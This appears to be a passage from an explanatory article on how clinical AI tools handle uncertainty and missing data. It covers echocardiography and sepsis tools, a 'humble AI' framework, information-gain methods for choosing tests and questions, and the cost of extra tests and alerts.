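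Rejection was more common among men and people with a family history of coronary disease, and less common among those with high cholesterol. Mahdavi and colleagues suggest unrepresentative training data as a possible cause, but they could not test this. The analysis covered nine characteristics and the p-values were between 0.03 and 0.049, so some of these differences may be due to chance. A hospital should still check who gets no result, since those patients lose any benefit the tool offers.

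When EchoGo Pro and the clinician both gave a definite answer, they agreed on 82% of patients. Most of those patients had no signs of disease, and the counts give a kappa of only about 0.30. Agreement was 72% for patients already known to have coronary disease and 84% for the rest. One likely reason is that EchoGo Pro receives only images, while clinicians also know the patient's history. In addition, EchoGo Pro estimates the risk of severe narrowing, whereas clinicians looked for parts of the heart wall that moved abnormally under stress, so some of the conflicts may not have been errors by either.

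### What cardiologists say they would do

Mahdavi and colleagues also surveyed 61 British cardiologists about disagreements with AI tools in general. Their most common response was to order more tests. Many would ask a colleague or review the patient's wider records, and a few would do nothing.

When the cardiologists had diagnosed coronary disease and an AI found none, they wanted, on average, to be 69% confident in their own diagnosis before taking no further action. When the AI found disease and they had not, they wanted to be 65% confident. Taken literally, the second answer means they would ignore a warning despite a 35% chance that the patient is ill, so the answers probably describe a general attitude better than a real threshold. Cardiologists with more confidence in AI wanted to be more certain before dismissing an AI that found no disease.

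The clinicians whom Baillie and colleagues interviewed trusted their own reading. They had found disease in patients whom EchoGo Pro rated as normal or low risk, and knew of no case in which it had detected something they had missed. EchoGo Pro also rejected images that they could read. Getting images it would accept kept some patients on dobutamine, the drug that makes the heart work harder, for longer than usual. The report could take 20 minutes or more, by which time many patients would have gone home. An immediate warning about image quality would be more useful, because staff could repeat the view while the patient was still there.

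### When the patient is unfamiliar

A tool can check some limits, such as age, with a simple rule, but unusual combinations of results are harder to recognise. The 2021 version of COMPOSER compared each patient's data with stored examples of patients with and without sepsis. If the data did not resemble either set closely enough, it returned "indeterminate" instead of a score.

The sepsis tool returned an indeterminate result in roughly 20% of the time periods it assessed for patients without sepsis and 8% for those with it. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues report far fewer false alarms than with an ordinary neural network, but say it is unclear how staff should treat an indeterminate patient differently from one with a low score. The label covers both patients with too little data, who may need a blood test, and patients unlike any in the tool's training data, for whom more data won't help.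 The researchers suggest grouping indeterminate results by how much data is missing, so that the screen could recommend laboratory tests where they would help.

### The "humble" AI framework

An international group led by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wants AI systems to point out their own limits. *Beyond overconfidence* (Cajas Ordóñez, Castro and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented example in which a system estimates a 72% probability of fluid in a 78-year-old's lungs, then displays a note to the doctor that it was trained mostly on data from younger patients. In the paper's version of the group's framework, BODHI, a complex case prompts the system to seek more information, and high stakes prompt it to defer to a human.

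MIT News' *How to create "humble" AI* describes a later version that uses an "Epistemic Virtue Score" to check whether its confidence is reasonable for the case. If its confidence exceeds what the evidence supports, the system can request a particular test or part of the patient's history, or recommend a specialist.

The tested version is a set of instructions for an existing language model, according to The Brighter Side of News' *MIT researchers look to create a more ‘humble’ AI*. The model first estimates its own uncertainty, lists missing information, writes one or two questions and notes any danger signs. It then replies to the clinician, and the type of reply depends on its confidence and the complexity of the case.

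| | Simple case | Complex case |
|---|---|---|
| High confidence | Proceed and monitor | Stay alert and consider alternatives |
| Low confidence | Ask questions and review | Refer to a human expert |

Arslan, Benke and colleagues (2026), in *An Engineering Framework for Curiosity Driven and Humble AI in Clinical Decision Support*, tested this on 200 written cases with two small OpenAI models. The share of replies with appropriate clarifying questions rose from 7.8% to 97.3% for GPT-4.1-mini and from 0% to 73.5% for GPT-4o-mini. The models' overall quality scores rose from 2.5% to 19.1% and from 0% to 2.2%, respectively. Communication scores fell by about 12 points, which the researchers consider an acceptable trade-off for more cautious replies.

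Some rise in questions is expected because the instructions tell the model to write them. Asking a question in 97% of cases does not show that the model can tell which cases need one. The framework also relies on the model's estimate of its own uncertainty, and some models remain highly confident in wrong answers. Maximin Lange, one of the researchers, told Managed Healthcare Executive that the group had tested the framework only on written cases. The next step is to try it with clinicians at a hospital group in Massachusetts.

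### Choosing the next test

The most useful test is one whose result would distinguish between the competing diagnoses and could change the treatment.

In the earlier example, one chatbot named pneumonia and another named a blood clot in the lung. Suppose the doctor is sure that the patient has one or the other and thinks the two are equally likely. The doctor can order two tests, a blood test for inflammation and a CT scan of the lung's blood vessels. The table shows invented results for 200 such patients, 100 with each disease.

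| Result | Patients with a clot | Patients with pneumonia | Chance of a clot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood test: high | 60 | 80 | 43% |
| Blood test: normal | 40 | 20 | 67% |
| CT: clot seen | 90 | 5 | 95% |
| CT: no clot seen | 10 | 95 | 10% |

Suppose the doctor would give blood-thinning drugs to anyone whose chance of a clot is above 20%. The patient would get them whatever the blood test showed, so that test cannot change the decision. But the doctor would withhold the drugs if the CT scan showed no clot, so the scan can change it. Withholding them would spare 95 patients with pneumonia the drugs but leave 10 clots untreated.

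A more cautious doctor, who would treat at any risk above 5%, would give the drugs whatever the CT scan showed. A test's value therefore depends on the doctor's threshold for treatment as well as the test's accuracy.

Software can compare the tests with a measure of uncertainty called entropy, where p is the probability of a clot:

uncertainty = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The value is 1 when p is 50% and falls to 0 when the diagnosis is certain. To judge a test, the software calculates the uncertainty that would remain after each possible result, then averages these values, weighted by how likely each result is. Here, the average would be 0.97 for the blood test and 0.38 for the CT scan. The expected information gain is the reduction in uncertainty, which is 0.03 for the blood test and 0.62 for the scan.

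Information gain does not take treatment into account. A test that moved the chance of a clot from 50% to either 25% or 75% would reduce uncertainty by 0.19, far more than the blood test, but both results would leave the patient above the 20% threshold. A system that ranks tests by information gain should therefore also show whether any result would change what the doctor does.

### Tools that recommend tests

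*Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making* (2023) describes SepsisLab, an early prototype that recommends laboratory tests. The prototype fills in each missing result with many plausible values and calculates how much the predicted risk of sepsis varies. It then estimates how much each test would reduce that variation and lists the five most useful. A doctor can click on a test to see how its result might change the prediction.

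On stored hospital records, the model had an AUC of 0.79 with no laboratory results and 0.90 with all of them. With only the 9.6% of results that SepsisLab selected, it reached 0.89. A small, well-chosen set of tests can therefore provide nearly all the benefit of the full set, at least for predicting sepsis.

Six clinicians who tried the prototype liked the recommendations, and one said they would be more useful than the hospital's existing sepsis alert. One warned that showing too much information at once would be a problem. The researchers did not measure whether anyone made better decisions.

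### Language models that ask for missing facts

Wong and colleagues applied the same idea to questions for the patient. Their system, MedClarify, lists possible diagnoses, writes several questions and asks the one with the highest expected information gain. It treats closely related diseases as partly the same diagnosis, so it favours questions that rule out whole groups of conditions. In one case, a 50-year-old man had severe pain in the lower chest. MedClarify asked about vomiting and alcohol, among other things, and correctly diagnosed inflammation of the pancreas, while a system that chose its questions less systematically diagnosed a heart problem.

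When the researchers removed most of the clinical details, MedClarify's accuracy was 26.9 percentage points higher than that of a model used without follow-up questions. It was only 5.7 points higher than that of the less systematic questioning method, so most of the gain came from using follow-up questions at all. MedClarify was still wrong in more than half the cases. Another language model also generated the patient's answers, whereas real patients may misunderstand a question or leave something out.

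*LLM-as-an-Investigator* (2026), summarizing earlier research, notes that simply telling a model to ask questions can also make it less accurate. Part of the difficulty is using the answers well. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) found that even when models asked equally informative questions, their final accuracy differed substantially.

Models also differ on when to ask for more information. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, 2026) tested versions of Qwen, Gemini and GPT on 50 artificial cases, each shown with 25%, 50%, 75% and all of the evidence. The models could make a diagnosis, ask for one more fact or hand the case to a clinician. In 137 of the 200 situations, at least two models chose different actions.

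Even after receiving all the evidence, Qwen requested more in half the cases, compared with 6% for Gemini and 2% for GPT. These requests may have been reasonable, because the models had not been told that nothing was left. But more information did not reliably make Qwen more accurate. When Qwen chose the next fact, it then made a diagnosis in 67.6% of cases, compared with 57.1% when it received a random fact, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.052). The effect on correct diagnoses was even less clear.

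A doctor with two chatbots may see a firm diagnosis from one and a request for a blood test from the other. The screen should show the request as a request, not as disagreement with the diagnosis or a failure to respond. It should also separate essential requests from those that are only useful. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) makes this distinction when scoring language models. Under its rubric, a model that misses an essential question cannot make up for it by asking other relevant ones, however many it asks.

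### The cost of more tests and more warnings

Mahdavi and colleagues estimate that if false positives rose by one percentage point across the 61,000 stress echocardiograms done in the United Kingdom each year, about 610 patients would have unnecessary investigations, costing roughly £1.4 million. Groups of AI agents may add to this unnecessary testing, because *CDPR* (2026) found that their discussions tended to produce requests for extra confirmatory tests. *CDPR* instead trains one model to take the cost of each test into account, and *ActiveMedAgent* (2026) does something similar for different types of evidence, such as scans.

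Spending less is not always better. Nori and colleagues report that physicians spent an average of $2,963 per case on the difficult cases in Microsoft's simulation, less than the AI panel, but were right only 20% of the time. In ordinary cases, a tool might save money by identifying tests that a patient doesn't need. *Artificial Intelligence in the Fight Against Antimicrobial Resistance*, a 2026 review, describes a model that could have avoided 29% of blood cultures in emergency patients while missing 1.1% of bloodstream infections. That estimate comes from past records, not from doctors using the model.

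Warnings about missing data also take up clinicians' attention. An emergency physician interviewed for SepsisLab reported more than 20 interruptions an hour. If COMPOSER scored every patient on a 20-bed ward hourly, and 20% of the scores were indeterminate, it would produce about four indeterminate results and fewer than one false alarm an hour. If every indeterminate result triggered an alert, staff would probably soon ignore them all.

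Most gaps should therefore appear as a short note beside the result. The system should interrupt the doctor only when the missing fact could change urgent care. It should also look for information the hospital already has before it recommends a new test. For the smoker with the disputed nodule, that means checking for an earlier chest X-ray. If the nodule was there five years ago and has not grown, cancer is much less likely, and the doctor can learn this without another scan.
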